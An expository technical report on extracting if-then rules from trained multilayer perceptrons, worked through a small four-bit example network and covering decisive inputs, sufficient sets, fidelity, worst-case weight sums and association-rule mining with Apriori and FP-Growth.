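# Extracting if-then rules from a trained multilayer perceptron by finding its decisive inputs

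## The network, its binary inputs and the rules sought

A multilayer perceptron is a neural network whose units are arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a nonlinear function to it. Rule extraction means describing a trained network with statements of the form "if these attribute values are present, then this output". *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) adopts a definition from Mark Craven's doctoral thesis, which says the description should be comprehensible and closely approximate the network's predictions. These two demands often conflict, because a complete list of rules can be enormous and therefore hard to read.

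Rules are useful because a trained network is a list of weights, and reading the weights rarely explains a decision. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, worked with a network of about 3,000 links that recognized promoters, the short stretches of DNA where gene expression begins. They argued that people can hardly rely on a network whose decisions they cannot follow, and that what it has learned is almost impossible to transfer to another kind of system. Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, had database users in mind, because a person can check an explicit rule and a database can run it as a query.

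Rule extraction from neural networks took shape as a field in the early 1990s, after a few forerunners. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, a systematic review of 89 papers and 81 methods, trace the first extraction method to Gallant's 1988 work on "connectionist expert systems". Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, presented KT, an algorithm that generated rules from trained networks with one or more layers, and tested it on wind shear detection with infrared sensors. In the same year Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, extracted rules from networks for two DNA problems. Publications were frequent through the 1990s, then became rarer until the recent interest in interpreting neural networks revived the subject.

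### What the network computes

Take a network with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and one hidden layer, meaning a layer between the inputs and the output. Hidden unit $j$ computes

$$h_j = f\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{ij}x_i - \tau_j\right),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the link from input $i$ to unit $j$, $\tau_j$ is the unit's threshold and $f$ is the activation function. The output unit does the same with the values $h_j$ in place of the inputs. (Many authors add a bias where this formula subtracts a threshold. The difference is only one of sign.) Training adjusts the weights and thresholds until the outputs match the known answers on a set of examples closely enough.

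The simplest activation function is a step function, which gives 1 when the unit's weighted sum exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise. Such a unit is already a yes/no condition on its inputs. Common training methods need smooth functions, however, and a smooth unit can give any value in a range. Most extraction methods therefore assume that after training every unit's output is near 0 or near 1. Towell and Shavlik state this assumption explicitly and note that a steeper activation function brings it closer to the truth. For example, if a unit's weighted sum is 2 and its threshold is 1, the difference $z$ is 1, and the usual logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, gives only 0.73. Multiplying the difference by 5 first, which makes the function steeper, raises the output to 0.993.

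A similar convention turns the final output into an answer. With a single output unit, one can read any value above 0.5 as yes and anything lower as no. Lu and colleagues gave each class its own output unit and took the class whose unit had the largest value. From here on, "the network's answer" is always the yes or no read from its output.

### From attributes to input bits

Database records usually contain attributes such as color or region rather than zeros and ones. Each attribute has a handful of possible values with no natural order. If red were coded as 1, green as 2 and blue as 3, blue would contribute three times as much as red to a weighted sum. The usual remedy is one-hot coding, which gives every value its own input bit and sets exactly one bit per attribute to 1.

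The documentation for scikit-learn's *OneHotEncoder*, a tool in a Python library for machine learning, has an example with two attributes, gender with two values and group with three. They need five bits, one for each value. A woman in group 1 becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. A man in group 4, a value absent from the data that defined the coding, can become 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, where the three zeros for group mean "none of the known values". An attribute with only two values can also be coded as a single bit that is on for one value and off for the other.

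The number of bits grows quickly. Each example in Towell and Shavlik's promoter problem was a string of 57 DNA nucleotides, each A, G, T or C, which makes 57 × 4 = 228 input bits. Most settings of those bits don't correspond to any DNA string, because there are $2^{228}$ settings but only $4^{57} = 2^{114}$ strings of 57 nucleotides.

Within a one-hot group, flipping one bit of a legal input always produces an illegal one, with either no value or two values for the same attribute. The network still computes an answer for an illegal input, but nobody trained it to give a sensible one. Testing the effect of changing an attribute's value therefore requires switching one bit off and another on. Rule premises can also be redundant. If the bit for group 2 is on, the premise "not group 1" adds nothing.

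Numbers can also be entered as bits once their range is divided into intervals. Lu and colleagues turned nine attributes into 86 bits, partly with a "thermometer" code, in which a higher value switches on more bits. A salary under 25,000 became 000001, and one from 25,000 up to 50,000 became 000011. One of the rules they extracted required one bit to be on, which happens only from age 60 upward, and another to be off, which happens only below age 40. The rule followed correctly from the weights, but they dropped it as redundant because no person can meet both conditions.

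### A small network and its data

A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the example from here on. It has four input bits, A, B, C and D, two hidden units and one output, and every unit uses the step function:

- Hidden unit 1 fires when $2A - 2D > 1$.
- Hidden unit 2 fires when $2B + 2C > 3$.
- The output is yes when at least one hidden unit fires.

Each bit stands for a separate two-valued attribute, so all sixteen combinations are legal. For hidden unit 1 the sum $2A - 2D$ is 2 when A is on and D is off, and otherwise 0 or −2, so the unit fires exactly for "A and not D". For hidden unit 2 the sum reaches 4 when both B and C are on and never exceeds 2 otherwise. The network therefore computes

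$$(A \wedge \neg D) \vee (B \wedge C),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". Four of the sixteen inputs satisfy "A and not D", and four satisfy "B and C". One input, with A, B and C on and D off, satisfies both, which leaves seven inputs with the answer yes.

The network's dataset has twenty rows. For each row, "Bits on" lists every bit that is on; all others are off.

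| Bits on | Number of rows | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | fires | silent | yes |
| B, C | 5 | silent | fires | yes |
| B | 3 | silent | silent | no |
| C | 3 | silent | silent | no |
| D | 2 | silent | silent | no |
| B, C, D | 1 | silent | fires | yes |

Only six of the sixteen possible inputs occur in the twenty rows, and no row contains both A and D. The fact that D cancels A is therefore visible only in the weights. The rows, however, show how common each combination is, which cannot be read from the weights. B and C occur together in six of the twenty rows, a share that data miners call the support of the pair.

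### Rules, premises and two kinds of condition

A categorical rule has the form "if premises, then output". Each premise states that an attribute value is present or absent, and the rule applies only when all its premises hold. For example, "if A and not D, then yes" has two premises. Categorical rules don't allow degrees, unlike fuzzy rules such as "if x is high and y is low, then class 1". A condition like "at least three of these four" can be written as four categorical rules with three premises each.

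*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) defines a rule as a pair $\varphi \Rightarrow \psi$, where $\varphi$ is a condition on the input and $\psi$ is a condition on the output. The rule applies to a network $N$ if $\psi(N(x))$ holds for every input $x$ that satisfies $\varphi$, so a single counterexample refutes it. In the example, "If B, then yes" fails because the network outputs "no" when B is the only active input.

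The premises of a true rule are a sufficient condition for its output. A necessary condition is one without which the output cannot occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary conditions for human life. They are not sufficient, since a planet may have both and no people. In the small network, "A and not D" is sufficient for yes but not necessary, because "B and C" also gives yes. No single attribute value is necessary for yes, but four conditions are: A or B must be on, A or C must be on, D must be off or B on, and D must be off or C on. Together these conditions are equivalent to the network's formula, so they could also be used to describe the network. Extraction usually works with sufficient conditions, since each can stand alone as an if-then rule.

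A set of premises is sufficient if it fixes the output whatever the remaining inputs are. This definition alone is much too broad, since fixing all four bits always fixes the output. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), a paper on classifying the nodes of a graph, therefore also requires that no smaller part of the set be sufficient, as is standard for what logicians call an abductive explanation. When only A is on, the premises "A, not B, not C, not D" suffice for yes, but so do "A, not D", and neither of those two premises can be dropped. When A, B and C are on and D is off, there are two minimal sufficient sets, "A, not D" and "B, C", and the definition gives no reason to choose one over the other.

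For a given input, a bit is decisive if flipping it, with all other bits fixed, changes the output. When only A is on, the decisive bits are A and D, because switching A off or D on changes the answer to no. D is decisive even though it is off. When only A, B and C are on, no bit is decisive, because a single flip breaks only one of the two sufficient sets and the other keeps the answer at yes. Changing the answer takes two flips, one in each set. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) covers such cases with contrastive explanations, which it defines as minimal sets of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while all other features stay fixed. This input has four, each pairing A or D with B or C.

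In this report, a sufficient set supports the output that the network actually gives. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) instead uses "sufficient reasons" for absent features whose presence would lead to a different decision. By that definition, D would be a sufficient reason for the row with A alone, since adding D turns yes into no.

### Fidelity and accuracy

A rule set's accuracy is the share of cases in which it gives the true answer. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is true.

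Suppose the recorded answers in the twenty rows match the network except in the last row, where B, C and D are on and the true answer is no. The network is then right in 19 of 20 rows. The rule set "if A and not D, then yes; if B and C, then yes", with no as the answer in all other cases, has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 95%. Adding the premise "not D" to the second rule raises accuracy to 100% but lowers fidelity to 95%, so the amended rules classify the rows better but describe the network less faithfully. Over all sixteen possible inputs, their fidelity is only 14 of 16, or 87.5%, because they also disagree with the network when all four bits are on.

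A fidelity figure means little unless one knows which inputs it was measured on. Wurm avoids the word "fidelity" because in the literature it often refers to agreement with the training data rather than with the network. Towell and Shavlik did measure agreement with the network, but on the training examples. On one of their DNA problems, finding the boundaries at which cells cut out superfluous DNA, their rules matched the network in 93% of cases. Agreement was 95% where the network was right and 31% where it was wrong. The rules therefore did not reproduce most of the network's mistakes, which is an advantage in a classifier but a problem for anyone who wants to know why the network makes them.

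A network with binary inputs and a yes/no output is a Boolean function, so a list with one rule for every yes-input reproduces it exactly. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) holds that extraction after training leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap", which seems too strong for such networks. In the example, the list has seven rules of four premises each, although two rules of two premises each are equivalent. With 228 bits the list is too long to write out, so any practical method has to search selectively or accept some disagreement with the network. Towell and Shavlik made a similar point in 1991 about exhaustive search through a unit's links: in the limit it reproduces the network's behavior, but there are too many combinations to carry it out.

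### Three ways of looking for rules

The standard classification of extraction methods, from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), groups them by how much of the network's interior they use.

Decompositional methods use the weights to find rules for each hidden and output unit separately, then combine them into rules from inputs to output. The formula for the small network was derived this way, by finding one condition per hidden unit and joining the conditions with the "or" of the output. DeepRED and ECLAIRE, which *Bern2Edge* (2026) cites as examples, apply this approach to the hidden layers of deeper networks.

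Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box, choosing inputs, recording the outputs and looking for rules that fit. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presents the best-known example, TREPAN, which grows a decision tree from the results of such queries. Sixteen queries cover every possible input to the small network. For a large network, a pedagogical method tests only a sample of the possible inputs, so its rules may fail on the others. However, the method works with any number of hidden layers, whether or not individual units mean anything.

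Eclectic methods mix the two. They examine the interior, typically the weights, but produce rules that run directly from inputs to output.

The borders are less firm than the names suggest. El Mekkaoui and colleagues class RX, the algorithm inside NeuroRule, as decompositional, while Hailesilassie lists it as eclectic. They also disagree about validity interval analysis, a technique from Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, that passes ranges of values through the network to test whether a rule can hold. Hailesilassie calls it pedagogical and the later review eclectic. (All of these methods start from a finished or nearly finished network. Building rules into a network, known as knowledge insertion, is a separate activity that Ciatto, Sabbatini and Agiollo (2025), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*,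 treat as the complement of extraction.)

The search for decisive inputs is the simplest kind of pedagogical method. It flips a bit, queries the network again and compares the answers, without using the network's weights. Each input pattern needs one query plus one more per bit, which makes five for the small network and 229 for a network with 228 independent bits. El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify several related procedures as pedagogical, including RxREN, which works backward from a network's outputs to find the inputs that matter and the ranges of values each class requires.

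Some versions use the weights, and most of those count as eclectic. One of the oldest is the 1990 causal index of Baba, Enbutu and Yoda, which multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the products. If both hidden units of the small network have the same positive weight $v$ to the output, the index is $2v$ for A, B and C and $-2v$ for D. The signs are right, because D works against yes and the others work for it. But A gets the same score as B, although A gives yes with every other bit off and B does so only with help from another bit. A ranking by influence cannot separate these cases, and most methods that score inputs stop at the ranking, without working out how the important inputs combine into a rule.

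## Finding inputs that settle an output alone

The shortest rule has a single premise, so the search for rules starts with single bits. Call a bit a *sole pattern* if it produces an output when no other bit is on. (This is a descriptive label, not an established term.) Another bit may still cancel that output. In the small network, A alone produces a yes, but D can cancel it, so A is a sole pattern even though "if A, then yes" is false. A bit that produces its output whatever the other bits are has a stronger property, being a sufficient set with one member. Turning on each bit alone finds sole patterns, and adding up weights can show that a bit is sufficient. Flipping the bits of a real input instead shows which bits the answer to that input depends on.

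### Turning on one bit

The test first queries the network with every bit off and records the output. It then queries the network once for each bit, with only that bit on. A bit passes if turning it on changes the output. The first query is needed because if the network already outputs yes with every bit off, a yes with one bit on is not due to that bit.

The small network outputs no when every bit is off. Switching on A alone activates hidden unit 1 and changes the output to yes, while switching on B, C or D alone leaves it at no. The test therefore selects only A.

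Passing the test proves only that the network answers yes when A is on and the other three bits are off. The network answers yes to five of the eight inputs with A on. The other three have D on and lack B, C or both. The share is the same for inputs with B on and for inputs with C on, so it doesn't identify a sole pattern. A differs from B and C in that the network answers yes when A is the only bit on.

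In some networks a pass does prove the rule. If switching on more bits can never turn a yes into a no, a bit that produces yes by itself produces it whatever the other bits are. A network without negative weights between its units has this property. The small network has one negative weight, D's, which is enough to make the inference invalid.

If we know which bits push against an output, we can make the test stricter and still use only one query per bit. The query turns on the bit being tested and all the bits that push against the output, and leaves the rest off. For example, the network outputs no when only A and D are on, which refutes the rule "if A, then yes". In a larger network, the same bit may push toward yes in one combination and toward no in another, in which case no single query represents the worst case.

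The test also can't reveal a bit that brings about no when it starts from the all-off input, because that input already gives no. Finding such a bit requires starting from an input that gives yes. For example, when only A is on, switching on D changes the answer to no, while switching on B or C leaves the answer unchanged.

### Flipping the bits of a real input

The same procedure can start from a row of data and find the row's decisive bits. It gives the following results on the twenty rows.

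| Bits on | Number of rows | Answer | Decisive bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | yes | A, D |
| B, C | 5 | yes | B, C |
| B | 3 | no | A, C |
| C | 3 | no | A, B |
| D | 2 | no | none |
| B, C, D | 1 | yes | B, C |

B and C are both decisive in the rows where they occur together, but neither gives a yes by itself, so a decisive bit isn't necessarily a sole pattern.

For a given input, a bit is decisive exactly when it belongs to every minimal sufficient set. If flipping the bit changes the answer, fixing all the other bits doesn't determine the output, so every sufficient set must include it. If flipping it changes nothing, the other bits together are sufficient, so they contain a minimal sufficient set that excludes it.

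The flip test therefore returns a complete rule whenever an input has only one minimal sufficient set. For the row with only A on, it returns A on and D off, which is the rule "if A and not D, then yes". When A, B and C are on, the test returns nothing, because the row has two minimal sufficient sets with no input in common. The test also returns nothing for the row with only D on, for a similar reason. Hidden unit 1 is inactive both because A is off and because D is on, and hidden unit 2 would stay inactive if B or C alone were turned on.

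Saito and Nakano based their extraction method, RN, on much the same idea. Baron's 1994 survey of the early work, *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, gives its steps. RN starts from a training example whose answer is yes. For each input variable, it finds the range of values over which the network's output stays yes while the other variables are held fixed. It joins these ranges with "and" to form a rule, then excludes the region around any no-example that the rule wrongly covers. If some yes-examples are still uncovered, it starts again from one of them.

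With binary inputs, a variable's range contains one value if the bit is decisive and both values if it isn't, so the premises of RN's first attempt are exactly the decisive bits. On the twenty rows, RN needs two rounds. It finds "A, not D" starting from A, and "B, C" starting from B and C. Together, these make up the network's whole formula.

The method does well because no row contains two causes at once. If an input had A, B and C all on, every range would contain both values, so the rule would have no premises and would give yes for everything. The repair step would then fail too, because the row with only D has no decisive bits either. The region around that row is the whole input space, and cutting it out would leave nothing. Diederich, Hayward and Pop (1994) also extracted rules one negation at a time in *RULENEG*, and called this "step wise negation".

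Counting how often each bit is decisive does not identify the sole patterns, because the count does not distinguish a bit that settles the output alone from one that does so only in combination with another. The count also depends on the data. In the twenty rows, A is decisive 12 times, B and C 9 times each and D 6 times, but over all sixteen possible inputs each bit is decisive exactly 6 times. A's lead comes from which combinations are common in the data.

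### Adding up the worst case for one unit

Queries establish facts about particular inputs. The weights allow a claim about all inputs at once, at least for a single unit. Write $w_i$ for the weight of bit $i$ and $b$ for the unit's bias, which is its threshold with the sign reversed. If bit $k$ is on, the worst that the other bits can do is to have every negative weight switched on and every positive weight switched off. So the unit fires whenever bit $k$ is on, provided that

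$$b + w_k + \sum_{i \neq k,\; w_i < 0} w_i > 0.$$

If the sum isn't positive, the unit doesn't fire on the worst-case input. For a step unit with independent bits, the test therefore passes if and only if the chosen inputs guarantee that the unit fires.

For A and hidden unit 1, the sum is −1 + 2 − 2 = −1, so A fails. The counterexample is the input with A and D on, so a rule for A needs the premise "not D". B and C each fail at hidden unit 2, where the sum is −3 + 2 = −1. No weight there is negative, but neither bit is enough on its own, so a rule for B also needs C. Testing the bit with the largest weight first can save work, because if it fails, every bit with a smaller weight fails too.

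The reverse test finds bits that keep a unit silent. A bit does this if the bias, the bit's own weight and all *positive* weights of the other bits add up to zero or less. For D and hidden unit 1 the total is −1 − 2 + 2 = −1, so D always silences that unit. D doesn't settle the network's answer, because B and C can still produce a yes through hidden unit 2.

An input can also settle the network's output without settling any hidden unit. Suppose one hidden unit fires for "X and not Y", another fires for "X and Y", and the output is yes when either fires. X fails the test at both hidden units, since Y can turn off either one. But one of the two always fires when X is on, so "if X, then yes" is true of the network. Passing the test at a hidden unit that is enough for a yes therefore proves the rule, but the rule may still hold if X fails at every hidden unit. Thrun's validity interval analysis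 propagates bounds on unit activations through all the layers.

In his connectionist expert systems of 1988, Gallant used a worst-case sum to draw conclusions while some inputs were still unknown. In the system Baron describes, the inputs stood for symptoms and the later layers for diseases and treatments. Each unit took the value 1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for unknown. Gallant added up the contributions of the known inputs and compared the absolute value of that sum with the sum of the absolute weights of the unknown inputs. If the first is larger, the unknown inputs cannot change the sign of the total, so the unit's value is settled.

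In this coding, hidden unit 1 fires when $a - d - 1 > 0$, where $a$ and $d$ are the values of A and D. If only A is known, and it is on, the known part of the sum is 1 − 1 = 0. D can raise or lower the sum by 1, so the unit's output is still undetermined. If only D is known, and it is on, the known part is −1 − 1 = −2. A can add at most 1, so the unit cannot fire. Both results are the same as before.

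Gallant's system could also justify a conclusion with a rule. It listed the inputs that supported the conclusion in order of weight and added them to the rule until the weights used outweighed the rest. If the first input was enough, the rule had only one premise. Doctors found the medical rules reasonable, but Gallant conceded that many extracted rules were irrelevant. He offered the system as a tool for knowledge engineers, not a replacement for them.

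### Sufficient activators and inactivators

The worst-case sum assumes that every unit's output is exactly 0 or 1. *Extraction of Conditional Belief Bases and the System Z Ranking Model* (Wilhelm, Hahn and Kern-Isberner, 2024) adapts it to smooth units, whose outputs only come near those values. For a chosen tolerance $\tau$ below 0.5, a unit is active if its output is at least $1-\tau$, inactive if its output is at most $\tau$, and ambiguous in between.

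A *sufficient activator* of a unit is a pair of sets of units from the previous layer. Whenever the units in the first set are active and those in the second are inactive, the unit itself must be active, whatever all the others do. A *sufficient inactivator* is a pair that guarantees inactivity in the same way. To test a possible activator, one computes the lowest output it allows and checks that

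$$\varphi\left(\beta + (1-\tau)P + \tau Q + R\right) \geq 1-\tau.$$

$\varphi$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is the bias. $P$ is the sum of the positive weights from units in the first set, $Q$ is the sum of the negative weights from units in the second set, and $R$ is the sum of all other negative weights. The weights in $P$ count only in part because an active unit may output as little as $1-\tau$. The weights in $Q$ also count in part because an inactive unit may output as much as $\tau$. The weights in $R$ count in full. When outputs are exactly 0 or 1, the weighted sum reduces to the worst-case sum for a step unit.

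Wilhelm and colleagues work through a network with three inputs, three hidden units, three outputs and no biases, at a tolerance of 0.3. One hidden unit weights the three inputs by 0.91, 0.81 and −0.09. The first input alone guarantees an output of $\varphi(0.7 \times 0.91 - 0.09) \approx 0.633$, below the required 0.7. The first two together guarantee 0.753, so they form a sufficient activator.

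Another hidden unit has weights of −0.44, 0.27 and 1.96. The third input settles this unit alone in the strong sense, whatever values the other two take, because $0.7 \times 1.96 - 0.44 = 0.932$ and $\varphi(0.932) \approx 0.717$. But this result depends on the tolerance. At 0.2, the guaranteed output rises to about 0.755 while the requirement rises to 0.8, so the same input fails. Wilhelm and colleagues suggest raising the tolerance when a unit has no activators or inactivators, which yields more rules by accepting weaker signals as "on".

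Adding members to a sufficient activator or inactivator can't make it insufficient, so they keep only the minimal ones. Their network has seven of these minimal sets. Two have a single member: the one just described and a hidden unit that is enough to activate one of the outputs. The other five combine two or three units, so most of the rules need more than one premise even in a network this small.

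They turn the minimal sets into rules of the form "if these units are active and those inactive, this unit is usually active", and draw conclusions from them with System Z, a method for reasoning with rules that allow exceptions. They prove that every classification reached this way matches the network's, but the rules may not classify some inputs that the network does.

They also tried a cruder approach, which reads a rule off the sign of each weight. On their example network, these rules failed to support the network's classification of a sample input, whichever way round they were written. A positive weight shows the direction of an input's effect, but the worst-case sum is needed to show that the effect is large enough to settle the output.

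### A baseline for one-hot attributes

So far "all other bits off" has been a legal input, because each bit of the small network stands for a separate two-valued attribute. Under one-hot coding it usually isn't. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, a method that extracts rules from weights, make the restriction explicit by requiring each attribute to take exactly one value. Their illustration is a network that classifies tomatoes as ripe or not. Color is red or yellow, and size is small, medium or big. With $r$ and $y$ for the colors and $s$, $m$ and $g$ for the sizes, the two hidden units compute

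$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 4r + y + s + 2m + 2g - 5),$$
$$h_2 = \max(0,\; 3r + 2y + 2s + 3m + 3g - 5),$$

and the answer is "ripe" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1. Of the six possible tomatoes, the network calls two ripe: the medium red one and the big red one.

Switching on one bit and leaving the rest off can't show whether a value settles the output, because every tomato has both a color and a size. In this test, every value seems to have no effect. Even red, which has the largest weights, leaves both sums below zero, so the answer stays "not ripe".

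Legal starting points give different results. Changing a medium yellow tomato to red makes it ripe, as does changing a small red tomato to medium or big. No single change is enough for a small yellow tomato. Whether red acts alone depends on the starting size, so we have to state the baseline when we claim that a value acts alone.

Several baselines can replace the all-off input:

- **The most common value of every attribute.** This is always a legal combination in the coding, but it may not occur in the data. In the twenty rows of the small network, each bit is off more often than on, so this baseline is the all-off input, which matches none of the rows.
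- **A "none" or "unknown" value.** An all-zero group then has a meaning. This works only if the training data contained such records, since otherwise the network never learned what to do with them.
- **Equal fractions for all values of an attribute.** Aerial+, a method for mining association rules with a neural network, builds its test inputs this way. They favor no value, though they aren't possible records either.
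- **Real records.** One changes a single attribute in many different records and counts how often the answer changes.

Real records seem the safest choice, because each test input then differs from a real record in only one attribute. In the small network, switching on A changes the output to yes in six of the eight no-rows. B is off in five no-rows, and switching it on changes the output to yes in three of them. The drawback is that an input that appears to settle the output alone may depend on the record's other attributes. Switching on B works only in the three rows where C is already on.

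Swapping values also changes what "decisive" means. Changing the medium red tomato to small alters the answer, but changing it to big doesn't, so size is decisive in the sense that some change of size matters. Flipping a single bit couldn't show this. In the promoter problem, each of the 57 positions has three alternative nucleotides, so a DNA string has 171 legal one-letter changes, whereas all 228 single-bit flips produce illegal inputs.

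The worst-case sum also needs correcting, because only one value of each attribute can be on. To test whether yellow keeps hidden unit 1 at 0, the uncorrected method adds all the other positive weights to yellow's 1. This gives 1 + 4 + 1 + 2 + 2 − 5 = 5, so yellow fails the test. But a yellow tomato isn't red and has only one size, so the largest sum it can reach is 1 + 2 − 5 = −2 in hidden unit 1 and 2 + 3 − 5 = 0 in hidden unit 2. Both units output 0, so "if yellow, then not ripe" holds for every size. The same calculation proves "if small, then not ripe" for both colors. Yellow and small therefore settle the answer in the strong sense. Starting from all bits off couldn't have revealed them, because the answer there is already "not ripe".

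Lal and Mithal build the correction into the weights. Within each attribute, they subtract the lowest weight from every weight and add it to the bias, which leaves the unit's output unchanged for legal inputs. Hidden unit 1 becomes $\max(0,\; 3r + m + g - 3)$. No weight is now negative, so the lowest sum that any set of chosen values can give is the total of their weights plus the new bias. Red alone gives 3 − 3 = 0, just short of a positive output, and red with medium gives 1.

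### Vaughn's key inputs

In 1996 M. L. Vaughn published a method for finding the inputs that a trained multilayer perceptron relies on. For each case, the method finds the inputs that activate the network's hidden units and ranks those inputs by significance. In *Interpretation and knowledge discovery from a multilayer perceptron network* (1997), Vaughn, Ong and Cavill applied it to a network that sorted life assurance applicants into standard and non-standard risks. They compared the results with the training data and judged that the network had learned sensibly.

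Vaughn, Cavill and colleagues (1998), in *Interpretation and knowledge discovery from a MLP network*, studied the diagnosis of low back pain. They derived a rule directly from a single training case, without searching through combinations of inputs, and proposed that medical experts validate the network by checking the top-ranked inputs. Vaughn, Cavill and colleagues (2001), in *A full explanation facility for a MLP network that classifies low-back-pain patients*, extended this to rules from all training cases and to average rankings for each diagnosis. A high rank is weaker evidence than a pass in the worst-case test, because an input that matters to a case may still need other inputs to settle the output.

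The back-pain network had 48 binary inputs, five hidden units and three outputs, one for each diagnosis. Vaughn, Taylor and colleagues (2002) report in *A Data Visualization Method for Investigating the Reliability* that it correctly classified 99% of its 97 training cases and 77% of 99 test cases. They also describe a warning for unfamiliar patients, which bears on the choice of a baseline. Each case gets a five-digit label that records which hidden units have outputs of at least 0.5. Only 12 of the 32 possible labels occurred among the training cases, and one of those belonged solely to a misclassified case. A new patient whose label matches none of the correctly classified training cases triggers a warning that the diagnosis may be unreliable.

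The same check can screen the artificial inputs that come from flipping and switching bits. In the small network, an input with A, B and C on makes both hidden units fire. None of the twenty rows produces that pattern, so the check would flag the input. It is less clear whether a flag predicts errors. Only three of the 99 back-pain test cases had labels that never occurred in training. The network classified two of the three correctly, which is close to its overall rate of 77%, and three cases are too few to establish a difference.

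The check can also miss an unfamiliar input. No row has both A and D on, but that input leaves both hidden units of the small network inactive, as eight of the rows do, so the check would raise no warning.

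## Finding inputs that settle an output only together

Neither B nor C settles the small network's answer alone, but together they guarantee a yes. The flip test can find such a pair, but only from a row where nothing else settles the answer. The alternative is to test combinations directly, but their number grows quickly with the size of the combination. With 228 input bits there are 25,878 pairs, almost two million triples and about 110 million sets of four.

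Data miners narrow the search by starting with combinations that occur often in the data, which they call frequent sets. A *frequent-set dependency* is a link between a frequent set and an output that no smaller part of the set has. (Like "sole pattern", this is a descriptive label, not an established term.)

### Support and confidence

Agrawal and Srikant (1994), in *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules*, looked for regularities in the sales records that shops had begun to collect with bar codes. A typical rule would be that 98% of customers who buy tires and auto accessories also have their car serviced. Two numbers describe such a rule. The *support* of a set is the share of rows that contain all of it, and a set is frequent if its support reaches a chosen minimum. The *confidence* of "if X, then Y" is the share of rows with X that also have Y:

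$$\text{confidence}(X \to Y) = \frac{\text{support}(X \text{ and } Y)}{\text{support}(X)}.$$

Here X is a set of attribute values and Y is the network's answer. With a minimum support of 0.25, a set must occur in at least five of the small network's twenty rows, and four sets do.

| Set | Rows | Support | Rows with answer yes | Confidence for yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.30 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 0.45 | 6 | 0.67 |
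| C | 9 | 0.45 | 6 | 0.67 |
| B, C | 6 | 0.30 | 6 | 1 |

D occurs in only three rows, so we exclude it. The answer is yes in 12 of the 20 rows, or 0.60, so a confidence of 0.67 for B is only slightly above the base rate. If we require a confidence of 0.8, two rules remain, "if A, then yes" and "if B and C, then yes". Only the rule for B and C describes a joint effect, because neither bit reaches 0.8 alone. With a threshold of 0.65, B and C would each pass alone, and the pair would no longer count as a separate dependency.

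The two rules have the same support and confidence, but only "if B and C, then yes" is true of the network, because D can cancel A.

So far the sets contain only bits that are on. To get a premise like "not D", we have to count bits that are off as items too, which raises the number of frequent sets from four to 31. Many of these are redundant. For example, nine of them describe the same six rows, the ones with only A on. A set is *closed* if adding any other item lowers its support. Of these nine, only "A, not B, not C, not D" is closed. Mining algorithms often keep only closed sets because every other frequent set has the same support as some closed set that contains it.

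All nine sets have a confidence of 1, but some of their rules are false for the network. The closed set gives a true rule with two unnecessary premises, "A, not D" gives the exact rule, and "A" gives a false one. "Not B, not C, not D" also gives a false rule, because the network outputs no when every bit is off. That rule has a confidence of 1 only because every row has at least one bit on.

### Apriori and FP-Growth

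Agrawal and Srikant's Apriori algorithm relies on the fact that adding an item to a set can never raise its support, because every row that contains the larger set also contains the smaller one. A set therefore cannot be frequent if any part of it is infrequent.

Apriori counts single items in its first pass through the data and drops the infrequent ones. Before each later pass, it forms larger candidate sets by joining frequent sets that differ only in their last item, and deletes any candidate with an infrequent subset. It then counts the remaining candidates. The search ends when a pass finds no new frequent sets.

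Agrawal and Srikant give an example in which the frequent triples are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 3, 4}. Joining them produces {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 3, 4, 5}. Apriori deletes {1, 3, 4, 5} without counting it, because {1, 4, 5} isn't frequent. Earlier algorithms extended each frequent set with other items from the row they were reading. For a row with all five items, they would have counted five candidates instead of one. In Agrawal and Srikant's tests, Apriori and a variant of it were about three times as fast as the earlier algorithms on small problems and more than ten times as fast on large ones.

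On the twenty rows, Apriori first counts A, B, C and D and drops D. It then counts A with B, A with C, and B with C. Only B with C is frequent, and there is no other frequent pair to join it with, so the search stops after counting seven of the fifteen possible sets of "on" bits.

FP-Growth avoids candidates such as A with B, which Apriori has to count before rejecting them. Jiawei Han, Jian Pei and Yiwen Yin published it in 2000. The algorithm counts single items, drops the infrequent ones, and sorts the remaining items in each row from most to least frequent. It then stores the rows as paths in a tree, where rows that start with the same items share nodes and each node has a count.

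The twenty rows fit in a tree with only four nodes below the root. B has a count of 9, and a C below it has a count of 6. Another C, with a count of 3, and A, with a count of 6, are directly below the root. The two rows with only D on have no items left. To find what occurs with C, FP-Growth follows the paths upward from both C nodes. B is above the C with a count of 6, so B and C occur together in six rows. No item is above A, so FP-Growth never considers a pair with A. In a larger tree, the algorithm collects the paths above an item into a smaller tree and repeats the procedure there.

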